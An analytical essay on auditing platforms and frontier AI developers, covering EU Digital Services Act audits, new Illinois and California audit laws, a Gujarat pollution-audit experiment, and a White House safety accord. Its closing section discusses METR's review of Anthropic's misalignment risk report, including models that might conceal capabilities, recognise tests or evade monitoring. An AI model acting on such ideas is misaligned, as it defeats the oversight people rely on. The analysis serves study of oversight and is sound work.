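Sometimes auditors lack a benchmark for what a right is meant to achieve. Article 38 entitles users to a feed that does not rely on profiling. Campaign groups complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this choice in place, so users had to make it repeatedly. EY's audits did not mention the problem. Both services pass if the option only has to exist, but on the campaigners' account they fail if it has to stay on until the user turns it off.

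FTI Consulting came closer to supplying its own benchmarks when it audited X. The law requires terms and conditions to be in clear and intelligible language, so FTI ran readability tests and disclosed the scores it required. These tests are crude because they mostly count long words and long sentences. But disclosing the scores let X see why it had passed or failed, and meant another auditor could repeat the test.

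Holznagel argues that auditors have to interpret the law, because Article 37 requires them to assess compliance with the DSA and not with the provider's reading of it. He thinks "benchmarks" in the European Commission's audit regulation can refer only to metrics. That is hard to reconcile with the recitals, which state that if a provider complies according to its own benchmarks and the auditor has remarks on them, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". An auditor who considers a provider's 72-hour benchmark too slow can say so and still pass the platform. The DSA ranks above the regulation, so Holznagel may be right about what the law requires, but the Commission's rules make it easy for auditors to defer to the client.

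### Auditing a risk assessment

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require the platform to assess each year the systemic risks that its service creates, such as harm to minors, the spread of illegal content or damage to public debate, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The auditor must consider whether the platform identified its risks appropriately, and compare how it dealt with each risk before and after a measure took effect.

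In the YouTube audit, EY inspected the scoring criteria, the thresholds and YouTube's reasons for how it rated each risk's likelihood and severity. Holznagel could not tell whether EY had questioned any of the ratings. Suppose a platform rates as "low" the risk that its feed will show lonely teenagers one sad video after another. An auditor can confirm from documents that a committee used the official scale and recorded its reasons. But to find out whether "low" is right, someone has to create test accounts that linger on such videos and measure how quickly the feed fills with them.

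Albert, who read all 19 first-round reports, found that most auditors assessed only procedure. Platforms must also carry out a risk assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on their risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when this assessment is needed. None of the three recommendations named a feature that the platform should have assessed. To name one, the auditor would have had to decide what counts as critical.

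X was the only service to receive negative conclusions on these duties in the first round. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected its risks. X told the auditors that a separate assessment of data risks existed, but never produced it. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. FTI objected that X counted this only as a way of reducing risk, and expected it to also assess any risk created by leaving the posts up.

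These are mostly findings about gaps in an assessment. FTI did not measure how many people X's recommender exposed to harmful posts. Its report shows how much a sceptical auditor can find by procedural means alone, and suggests that the milder conclusions in other audits were partly due to the auditors as well as the platforms. However, Holznagel acknowledges that X may have been less compliant than the others.

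X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's continuing investigation and the uncertain meaning of the law. It then hired a different auditor, the accounting firm BDO, for its second audit, which covered 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025 (X, 2025). The law allows a company to change auditors, and some EU audit rules require it periodically. BDO gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation, so its audit does not establish whether X repaired its risk assessment, a question FTI had answered.

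### Obligations under investigation

BDO was following a common practice. It belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group advised auditors that they should often give no conclusion on an obligation the Commission is already investigating. For this reason, auditors gave no conclusion on the main risk duties of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress in the first round. EY skipped 14 provisions in its Facebook audit, and KPMG skipped six in its TikTok audit.

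The auditors argue that the Commission may hold important evidence they have not seen. Albert suspects they also fear being sued or disciplined if the Commission later contradicts them. That fear is understandable, but their argument would apply to any audit. An auditor can never rule out that someone else has better evidence, which is one reason why reasonable assurance is not absolute. EY wrote that Meta had cooperated fully and imposed no limits on its work, so EY had the same access it would have had without an investigation.

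Holznagel points out that nothing in Article 37 permits auditors to skip auditing an obligation because a regulator is investigating it. On his reading of the regulation, outside signs of a problem should raise "reasonable doubts", which make tests compulsory. The auditors can answer that the regulation provides for audits that end without a conclusion, because it requires them to explain the reasons when this happens. It does not specify whether an investigation is a good enough reason. According to Albert, the Commission had not formally addressed the question by December 2025.

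On 6 November 2026 the Commission published its own preliminary findings that TikTok had not adequately assessed or reduced the "rabbit hole" effect of its For You feed (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The feed can show users one video after another about sadness, isolation or body image because they watched similar ones before. The Commission has also fined AliExpress €550 million in a case about illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods.

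If the Commission punished a platform for something an auditor had approved, that would be a strong test of these audits. Neither case provides one for the first round, because KPMG, which audited both companies, had declined to conclude on their risk assessments. When an auditor declines to conclude, readers have no opinion where they most need one. They also lose the best chance to find out how reliable the audits are, because there is no conclusion that could be proved wrong.

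### Were criteria the missing piece?

Brown, the auditor who signed the Eightfold opinion, regards the DSA as proof that the accounting profession's framework works for algorithms. The Commission modelled its rules on ISAE 3000, and he says the resulting engagements had a coherent structure and auditors understood what they had to report. In his view, the difficulty was judging how algorithms behave, because criteria for that barely existed and each firm had to write its own from the text of the law and its private view of what was sufficient. Brown has an interest in this conclusion, since his firm, BABL AI, lobbied for this design and would gain from more such audits.

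EY audited the recommender systems of YouTube and Facebook under the same article of the Digital Services Act, but it asked an easier question in the Facebook audit. Neither the firm nor ISAE 3000 can explain the difference. A shared criterion, such as "the setting works on at least 99 percent of days", would have required all the auditors to ask the same question. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* also found wide variation outside recommender systems, in how the reports on eight platforms documented the duty to let influencers label paid content.

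Solarova and colleagues also blame the method, arguing that traditional auditing developed for fairly static systems such as ledgers and may be structurally unable to deal with software that keeps learning. They propose tests with simulated users, in which an auditor creates accounts that differ in only one respect, lets them scroll and compares their feeds. The comparison needs a baseline, because even identical accounts see different videos. Suppose two accounts with the same setting share 60 of their first 100 videos, and two accounts with different settings share 58. The setting then makes almost no difference, although an auditor who looked only at the second pair might think it had changed 42 videos.

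Such tests can expose false information that a review of documents would accept. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of accounts that had never posted a comment, in which TikTok explained 34 percent of the videos it showed them with the words "You commented on similar videos". The tests also have weaknesses, because session length or the invented user's age can alter the result.

Their proposal is easier to reconcile with Brown's view than they suggest. ISAE 3000 does not stop auditors from using simulated accounts as evidence, and the Commission's recitals mention similar methods. Their criticism applies to what the firms chose to do. It is also based on the public versions of four first-round reports, so the confidential annexes may describe more testing than the researchers could see.

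Some of the audits' problems had causes other than missing criteria. KPMG knew what it wanted to establish about TikTok's settings but lacked the evidence. The auditors who skipped obligations under investigation did so because of the investigations. A better definition of "systemic risk" would not have changed that, or stopped X from replacing a critical auditor. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) studied how the audits of all 19 first-round services checked the platforms' transparency reports, which consist largely of counts, and found significant verification problems there too.

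The claim that the framework held also overstates how well it worked. ISAE 3000 allows an auditor to accept an engagement only if the criteria are suitable. If criteria for algorithmic behaviour were largely absent, as Brown says, auditors should have withheld conclusions that depended on it under that rule. Some gave positive conclusions and disclaimed any assurance on the algorithms in the same report. The law requires platforms to be audited on every obligation, which pressures auditors to accept criteria they might otherwise refuse.

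The rules on minors offer a test of Brown's argument. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, which say that asking users for their age is not sufficient and that high-risk content requires age verification. KPMG expects auditors to use the guidelines as their main benchmark from the third round. Most companies now compare their own measures with them, according to Scott and Jahangir. FTI's verdict on Pornhub is weak evidence that the guidelines matter, because FTI had reached the same verdict the year before. If poor criteria were the main obstacle, different auditors should now reach similar conclusions about platforms with similar age checks. If their conclusions still differ widely, or if auditors still decline to give one wherever the Commission is investigating, better criteria will not be enough.

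## Audits required by law: Illinois and California

The EU required platforms to hire auditors before anyone had agreed how to audit an algorithm, and Illinois has done much the same with the developers of the most powerful AI models. On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the first state law in the United States to require yearly independent audits of these developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill, SB 315, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

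Laws in California and New York already require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither law requires an audit, according to the law firm Cooley. In September 2026 California passed two laws about who may audit AI, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor.

### Who has to be audited in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The total includes later training, so a general-purpose model built with 0.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and improved with another 0.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> is a frontier model.

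Only a "large frontier developer" needs an auditor, meaning a frontier developer whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with an equally powerful model and revenue of $400 million must publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but doesn't need a safety framework or an audit.

The framework deals with catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The audits therefore don't cover matters such as whether an employer's chatbot ranks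 job applicants fairly.

The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028. The Act does not specify what period an audit must cover or when the auditor must finish. An auditor who started work in January 2028 might find a framework only a few days old and could assess little beyond its design, as in a Type 1 report. A year later, the auditor could test whether the developer had followed it.

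### What the auditor examines

The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the Act. The table lists its main duties, with tests that an auditor might choose.

| Duty under section 10 | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Take several model releases and compare each step with the framework |
| Publish material changes to the framework within 30 days, with reasons | Compare the internal versions with those on the website |
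| Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model | List the models released during the year and look for missing reports |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from the developer's own use of its models | Compare the summaries with the assessments behind them |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Compare public claims with test results |

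Under the Act's text, the audit covers only part of the Act, although Cooley describes it as covering the whole. For example, the duty to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours is in section 15, which the audit does not cover. The framework must address how the developer detects incidents, so an auditor could examine that without checking whether every report reached the state on time.

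The auditor must state in the report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements where appropriate. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The report also lists the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kind of information they reviewed.

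Auditors are entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The Act does not specifically mention a right to test a model or interview staff, so an auditor would be wise to put both in the contract. The developer may require auditors to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor without copies or detailed notes has little evidence to show anyone who later checks the work.

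The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. State officials also receive the redacted copy, and the permitted redactions still apply if they ask for access to the report. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

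The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to get the audit, publish the report or follow the developer's own framework. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest developer that needs an audit, and 0.002 percent for one with revenue of $50 billion. Only the Attorney General can sue under the Act, and it sets no penalty for an auditor who does poor work.

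### No stated level of assurance

The Act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but does not specify reasonable or limited assurance. American accountants normally use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean the rules for auditing financial accounts. Their separate attestation standards fit this work better, but they cover both examinations and reviews, so they would not determine the level of assurance either. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models, but does not have to be an accountant.

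The word "audit" and the required detailed assessment of controls suggest that Illinois legislators expected reasonable assurance, the higher level. An auditor who mostly asked questions and compared figures could hardly assess controls in detail. But the Act requires only "a description of whether" the developer has substantially complied, and it does not prescribe the wording of the auditor's opinion. For platform audits, the European Commission explicitly requires reasonable assurance on every obligation. The Illinois legislature has not told any agency to write similar rules.

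The Act also does not define "substantially", which leaves that judgement to the auditor the developer has hired. Suppose a framework requires 40 safety tests before each release, and the developer ran 38. One auditor might call that substantial compliance. Another might check which two tests were missing and find that they were the only ones on biological weapons. The second auditor's approach is better by the accounting principle of materiality, because the nature of a failure can matter more than the number of failures.

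### A framework the developer writes itself

The developer sets most of the requirements that the auditor checks, because the Act requires the developer to follow its own framework and the developer decides what that framework demands.

Two imaginary developers, Alder and Birch, test their models with the same 200 questions about making biological weapons. If a model answers at least 40 percent of the questions as well as an expert would, Alder's framework allows its release only behind a filter that blocks 99 percent of dangerous test requests. Birch sets its threshold at 90 percent, and above that its framework requires senior managers to review the safeguards.

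Both companies' new models score 70 percent. Alder builds a filter that blocks 98 percent of the test requests and releases its model anyway, while Birch releases its model with no filter. Birch's auditor can report full compliance. Alder's auditor finds that the company broke its own rule, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty, even though Alder's model is much better protected. A lawyer would have good reason to advise either company to make modest promises.

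The Act does prevent some evasions. A framework must cover ten topics, so Birch cannot leave out thresholds or ignore models that only its own staff use. Birch must also explain how it reviews safeguards before release, protects unreleased models from theft and uses outside experts to assess risks. It must publish all of this, so anyone can compare its 90 percent threshold with Alder's 40 percent. It also may not mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Birch advertised that it never releases a model with dangerous biological skills, releasing one that scored 70 percent could make that claim unlawful.

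These minimum contents are mostly topics, though, and the framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. Birch could write that it consults outside experts "where appropriate". If its next model scores 92 percent, Birch could also raise its threshold to 95, release the model, and publish the change with a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change. An auditor should therefore check when each change was made and which release it allowed.

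An auditor who follows the accountants' rules has some grounds to resist a vague framework. A promise to apply "appropriate safeguards" would fail their test of reliability, because two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about whether it had been kept. Birch's threshold would pass easily because it is precise and public. Its only fault is that it may be far too high. The Act asks auditors to recommend ways to comply with section 10, so their recommendations need not address that fault.

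The case for letting developers write their own frameworks is that nobody yet knows the right thresholds. Anthropic argued in 2024 that it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today" and that the way to learn was to build a prototype system of outside testing, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 813* (2026). A developer can revise its framework as tests improve, whereas a threshold fixed in a statute could soon be out of date.

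The committee also records that Anthropic has since moved towards binding rules. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties in four risk areas, and for powers to block unsafe models. The company also proposed that an outside evaluator publish a review stating whether it disagrees with the developer's risk assessment. Under that proposal, Birch's evaluator could write that a threshold of 90 percent is dangerous, whereas the Illinois auditor does not have to judge whether it is.

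### California's registry of auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the two California laws on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive, a trade publication, describes them as a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI. Both bills changed a great deal before becoming law, so descriptions of earlier drafts can be misleading.

The final text of the first law, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit", which assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs for its AI to comply with state law. The imaginary hiring company's auditor would have to register to check whether the company's bias controls satisfied California law, but probably not if the auditor only measured the model against the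 company's own fairness targets.

To register, an auditor submits its contact details, any certifications it holds, a short description of its services and a procedure that refers to the standards it applies. The law requires no examination or minimum qualification. The agency must state that registration is not an endorsement. However, auditors must also display their registration number on advertisements for covered audits, and a buyer could easily mistake it for a licence.

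The independence rules are more demanding. An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement, although reasonable pay for the audit is allowed. It may not audit a system or control that it materially helped to design or operate. It also may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client in a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. AIUC, which helps companies fix their controls before testing them, might have difficulty meeting the second rule if it carried out covered audits.

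An earlier draft would also have made auditors wait 12 months after the audit before taking a job with the client. The enacted law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the client could apply the day after signing the report.

The report must describe the audit's scope, results and limitations, including any gaps in the evidence or access. Auditors must keep their supporting documents for ten years. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

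Licensed accountants must also register, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and report contents if they follow their profession's standards, including the AICPA's attestation standards. Their reports must still address the required subject matter. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. Relying on the profession's standards avoids giving accountants two sets of rules for the same work, and the profession's independence rules are older and more detailed than the new ones. However, a general duty of professional competence may not ensure that an accounting firm understands how a model fails.

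### California's verification organisations

The second law, SB 813, is about independent verification organisations, a smaller group of auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The table is based on the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and the committee's analysis of the June version.

| Version | Who would set the standards | What a favourable assessment would do |
|---|---|---|
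| Early AI drafts | Private organisations designated by the Attorney General | Give the developer a defence in injury lawsuits, or in a later draft a presumption that it took reasonable care |
| June 2026 | A new state commission | Show that a system substantially exceeded the legal minimum |
| Enacted law | No new state standards for AI systems; each organisation proposes its own metrics and methods | Count as relevant evidence in a lawsuit, without settling it |

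Under the enacted law, the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for designating these organisations. It must consider whether an applicant can assess risks and choose suitable metrics, has enough technical staff, and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. An organisation may accept payment from those companies at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation for reasons such as conflicts of interest or misrepresentations in audit reports.

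Developers are not required to use these organisations. The main reason to do so may be that a developer accused of causing harm could cite in court an audit under a standard identified through the law. The early drafts offered developers a much larger benefit, protection from lawsuits, which was also more dangerous because a lenient organisation could have sold it. An injured person would then have had to overcome a certificate that the developer had paid for.

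Other governments have been more cautious about deciding who may audit. Virginia has begun with a feasibility study. The British government's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance starts with plans for a voluntary code of ethics for auditors and work on the skills they need.

### The Gujarat experiment

In Illinois the developer chooses and pays its auditor, and California's laws allow the same arrangement. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that tested an alternative in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants that could pollute heavily had needed a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The economists ran the experiment with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010.

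The old system had several safeguards. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could bar firms that filed false reports. But plants picked their own auditors and paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, although a thorough audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

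The study covered 473 plants. The researchers left 240 in the old system and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

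Late in the second year, the engineers also took readings at a sample of plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare reported and measured pollution in both groups. Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Under the new one, that share fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. According to University of Chicago Urban Labs, auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59 percent.

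Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. Owners probably made these cuts because they expected the regulator to learn how much their plants really polluted.

Nine audit firms worked in both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. When the researchers compared the same firms' work across the two systems, they found that the firms reported more accurately when the plant could not choose or pay them and somebody might check their readings. The improvement therefore did not come simply from honest auditors replacing dishonest ones.

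The reform did not remove all the distortion. A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), gives the share of particulate readings that fell just below the limit, where a false figure attracts little attention. Under the old system, 73 percent of the auditors' readings were in that band, against 19 percent of the engineers'. Under the new system, the shares were 39 and 14 percent. The report also gives preliminary results from a separate trial, in which raising government inspections from about two to about four a year did not significantly reduce pollution.

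Because the four changes were made together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The researchers think they reinforce one another. Random assignment alone would not help if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements, and raising the fee without the other changes would leave room for side payments. According to the project page of Duflo and colleagues, Gujarat's regulator was changing its rules in response to the findings.

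### How the new laws compare

| | Gujarat's new system | Illinois | California's registry (AB 1405) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Random draw | The developer | The law leaves it open |
| Who pays | A central fund | The developer | The law allows the audited company to pay |
| What protects the fee | Fixed in advance, later tied to accuracy | May not depend on the result | Must be reasonable |
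| Does anyone repeat the work? | Yes, a random 20 percent | Not required | Not required |
| What happens to a bad auditor | Lower pay in the second year | No penalty in the Act | Removal from the registry |

The Illinois rule on fees stops a developer from paying more for a clean report. It does not stop the developer from hiring someone else next year, as X did after FTI Consulting's critical audit. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $400,000 on each yearly audit, and the developer rehires it each time with probability *r*. The expected number of further audits is

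$$\frac{r}{1-r}$$

In a hypothetical example, a consistently lenient auditor has a 90 percent chance of being rehired each year, and a strict one has a 50 percent chance. The lenient auditor can expect nine more audits and the strict one can expect one. If each audit is worth $400,000, leniency is worth $3.2 million, even though no payment depends on an audit's result. The pressure to be lenient would be strong in a market with only a handful of developers, where one lost client could be a large part of an auditor's business.

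The Illinois Act also forbids either party to have a financial interest in the other. This clearly rules out owning shares in a client, but it is less clear whether it rules out a lucrative consulting contract, because the Act does not define "financial interest". California's ban on auditors reviewing their own work is more specific, but it covers only audits of compliance with state law, which in context seems to mean California's. An auditor hired for the Illinois audit would probably not need to follow California's ban.

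California's registry resembles the part of Gujarat's system that failed. Gujarat used certified auditors, required qualifications and threatened to bar auditors who cheated, but it still got false reports. California requires less than Gujarat did when an auditor registers. Its complaints procedure would work best when an employee or client reports misconduct, but a client that has received a clean report it didn't deserve has no reason to complain.

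Some of the Gujarat design could carry over to AI. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the Act, so legislators could extend that charge into a fund that pays auditors. The state could also have a second firm repeat part of each audit. If an auditor reported 50 tests of controls but invented the results of five, a second firm that repeated ten of the 50 at random would have about a 69 percent chance of including at least one of those five. That risk would strongly deter a firm that depends on its reputation.

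Random assignment would be harder because few firms can yet audit a frontier developer, and some of them may have conflicts of interest. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, with similar enough training to replace one another. The quality of a safety decision is also harder to recheck than a pollution reading. Two engineers with the same instruments should get similar readings from one chimney, but two experts might disagree about whether Alder's filter was good enough. A second firm could still check whether Alder's test took place and gave 98 percent, which would at least expose invented evidence.

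The researchers caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. A large accounting firm has more to lose from a scandal than a small environmental auditor in Gujarat, so outright fabrication may be rarer among large firms. Milder leniency, such as accepting a weak explanation or calling a serious deviation minor, is harder to detect and so may be more common.

### Did the audit laws come too early?

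California's Chamber of Commerce strongly opposed a draft of AB 1405. Its representative, Laura Bennett, called the bill "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards and professional frameworks for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal, a website that covers public meetings. She warned that a registry without clear standards would encourage inconsistent audits and create distrust. The chamber speaks for businesses that would bear the costs, but the enacted law partly reflects its objection, requiring auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

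At the same hearing, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits with audited company accounts, which he said businesses would not work without. The history of those accounts supports another reply to the chamber, that demand for audits creates standards. American law required listed companies to publish audited accounts from the 1930s, but the accounting profession did not adopt its first generally accepted auditing standards until the late 1940s. Few firms will pay to develop methods for auditing frontier developers until somebody has to buy the audits, and Illinois has given those firms about 18 months' notice of its requirement.

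But demand can also produce bad audits. Gujarat had required audits for 13 years before the experiment began. The legal limits were exact figures, and there were established methods of measurement. But the plants wanted cheap reports that showed compliance, and auditors supplied them. After two rounds of compulsory audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, auditors still relied heavily on the platforms' own definitions, and the new benchmark on protecting minors came from the European Commission.

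Audit laws are therefore more likely to lead to good standards if someone other than the audited company can insist on them. In Illinois, the Attorney General might challenge a framework that barely mentions a required topic, or large customers might refuse to accept a threshold like Birch's. Redactions will make it harder for both to do so. California's criteria for verification organisations are due by 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois audit duty begins. Developers could use them to choose a competent auditor, but Illinois does not require this, and the criteria will not settle whether a threshold of 90 percent is too high.

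## Outside review of frontier AI developers

Illinois will not require its yearly audits until 2028, but six companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (listed as SpaceX in a later timetable). The promise goes back to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which their executives signed with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026.

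### The White House accord and its timetable

The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. It calls for four layers of control over frontier models, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
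2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives reports from everyone in the first three layers.

A listed company already has much the same arrangement for its accounts, with internal auditors, external auditors and an audit committee, but the audit of accounts is backed by law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the government announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the accord deliberately light-touch. It mentions that laws might follow, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic and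 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a start.

The accord had no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. No date has been set for the auditors to finish.

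This order is awkward for an accountant, who needs suitable criteria before accepting the work. The most obvious criteria are the company's own minimum standards, which are due a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor. A firm hired in December could plan its work in the meantime, but if it helped write the standards, it would later be judging its own advice. The third layer also concerns whether controls work, which suggests a Type 2 report. If the controls start on 31 January, a report on six months of operation cannot appear before August.

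The accord also leaves open most of what determines an audit's value. Desai, the head of the audit and certification firm Schellman, points out that it does not define who may do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour, as the table shows.

| Left open | A lenient choice | A strict choice |
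|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The company's own standards, which outsiders never see | Published standards with exact thresholds |
| Level of assurance | Interviews and a reading of documents | Reasonable assurance that the controls worked all year |
| Independence | A firm that helped to design the controls | A firm with no other business with the company |
| Publication | A report for the board only | A public report that marks every redaction |

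### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Frontier developers already get outside reviews, mostly from technical specialists. METR, a research organisation funded by donations, tests what AI models can do autonomously and comments on developers' accounts of the risks. In October 2026 it published a review of one section of an Anthropic risk report.

Anthropic had published the report, its second, on 14 August. It is 186 pages long and covers February to July 2026, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The section METR reviewed is about misalignment, which is when a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

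The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they conceal. Several concern the models' goals, including the claim that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Others concern safeguards, which Anthropic expects would probably stop a misaligned model from causing a catastrophe. Anthropic also claims to have considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

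An argument like this is hard to check because its claims depend on one another. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each that a model has a harmful goal, that tests miss it, and that the safeguards then fail. If these chances are independent, the risk is 1 in 1,000. But a model that can tell when it is being tested may also be good at telling when it is being watched. If the safeguards fail half the time in the cases the tests missed, the risk is 1 in 200. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, so a reviewer has to ask how many of the eight claims would fail if that were true.

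Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight" and state that they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They therefore saw material that the public did not, but they did not examine the underlying records or the models for this review. METR's March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by an earlier model had also drawn on METR's own measurements of that model's abilities and on outside research (METR, 2026).

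The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggests.

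If a model is safe because it is weak, the next model may not be safe. A reader can therefore learn very little from this review about a model released after July 2026, whereas agreement based on strong safeguards might have applied to later models for a while.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR made minor changes after the company's feedback but changed none of its conclusions before publication. That is to Anthropic's credit, since the review is critical. A veto can still distort what the public learns over time. If six of ten such reviews are favourable and four are critical, and a company blocks two of the critical ones, readers see six favourable reviews and two critical ones. They conclude that a quarter of reviews are critical, when the true share is 40 percent.

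### The review as an assurance engagement

METR presents its work as an external review, so it would be unfair to fault it for missing a standard it did not claim to meet. Comparing the review with that standard is still useful, because a company could offer a similar review to satisfy the accord's third layer.

| Part of an assurance engagement | In METR's review | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Anthropic, which also did the measuring by rating its own risk | Yes |
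| Practitioner | METR, which Anthropic does not pay | Yes, though not under accountants' rules on independence and quality control |
| Intended users | Anyone who reads METR's website | Partly, since no particular group and decision are named |
| Subject matter | The risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as of July 2026 | Yes |
| Suitable criteria | Graded words such as "low" and "somewhat unlikely" | Doubtful |
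| Sufficient evidence | Anthropic's internal report | No |
| Written conclusion | A best guess, with reasons and doubts | Yes, in a form accountants do not use |

The criteria are the hardest part to supply. Two competent reviewers could apply "low" consistently if it meant, for example, a chance below 1 in 10,000 a year and they had an agreed way to estimate that chance. No agreed method exists for an event that has never happened. One reviewer may therefore rate a risk "low" and another rate the same risk "very low". Anthropic itself moved from one rating to the other within six months.

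The evidence is weaker here because METR read Anthropic's account of its own tests and safeguards, whereas the hiring company's auditor opened the release log. Expert readers can find gaps and contradictions in such an account, but they cannot tell from it whether a test took place as described.

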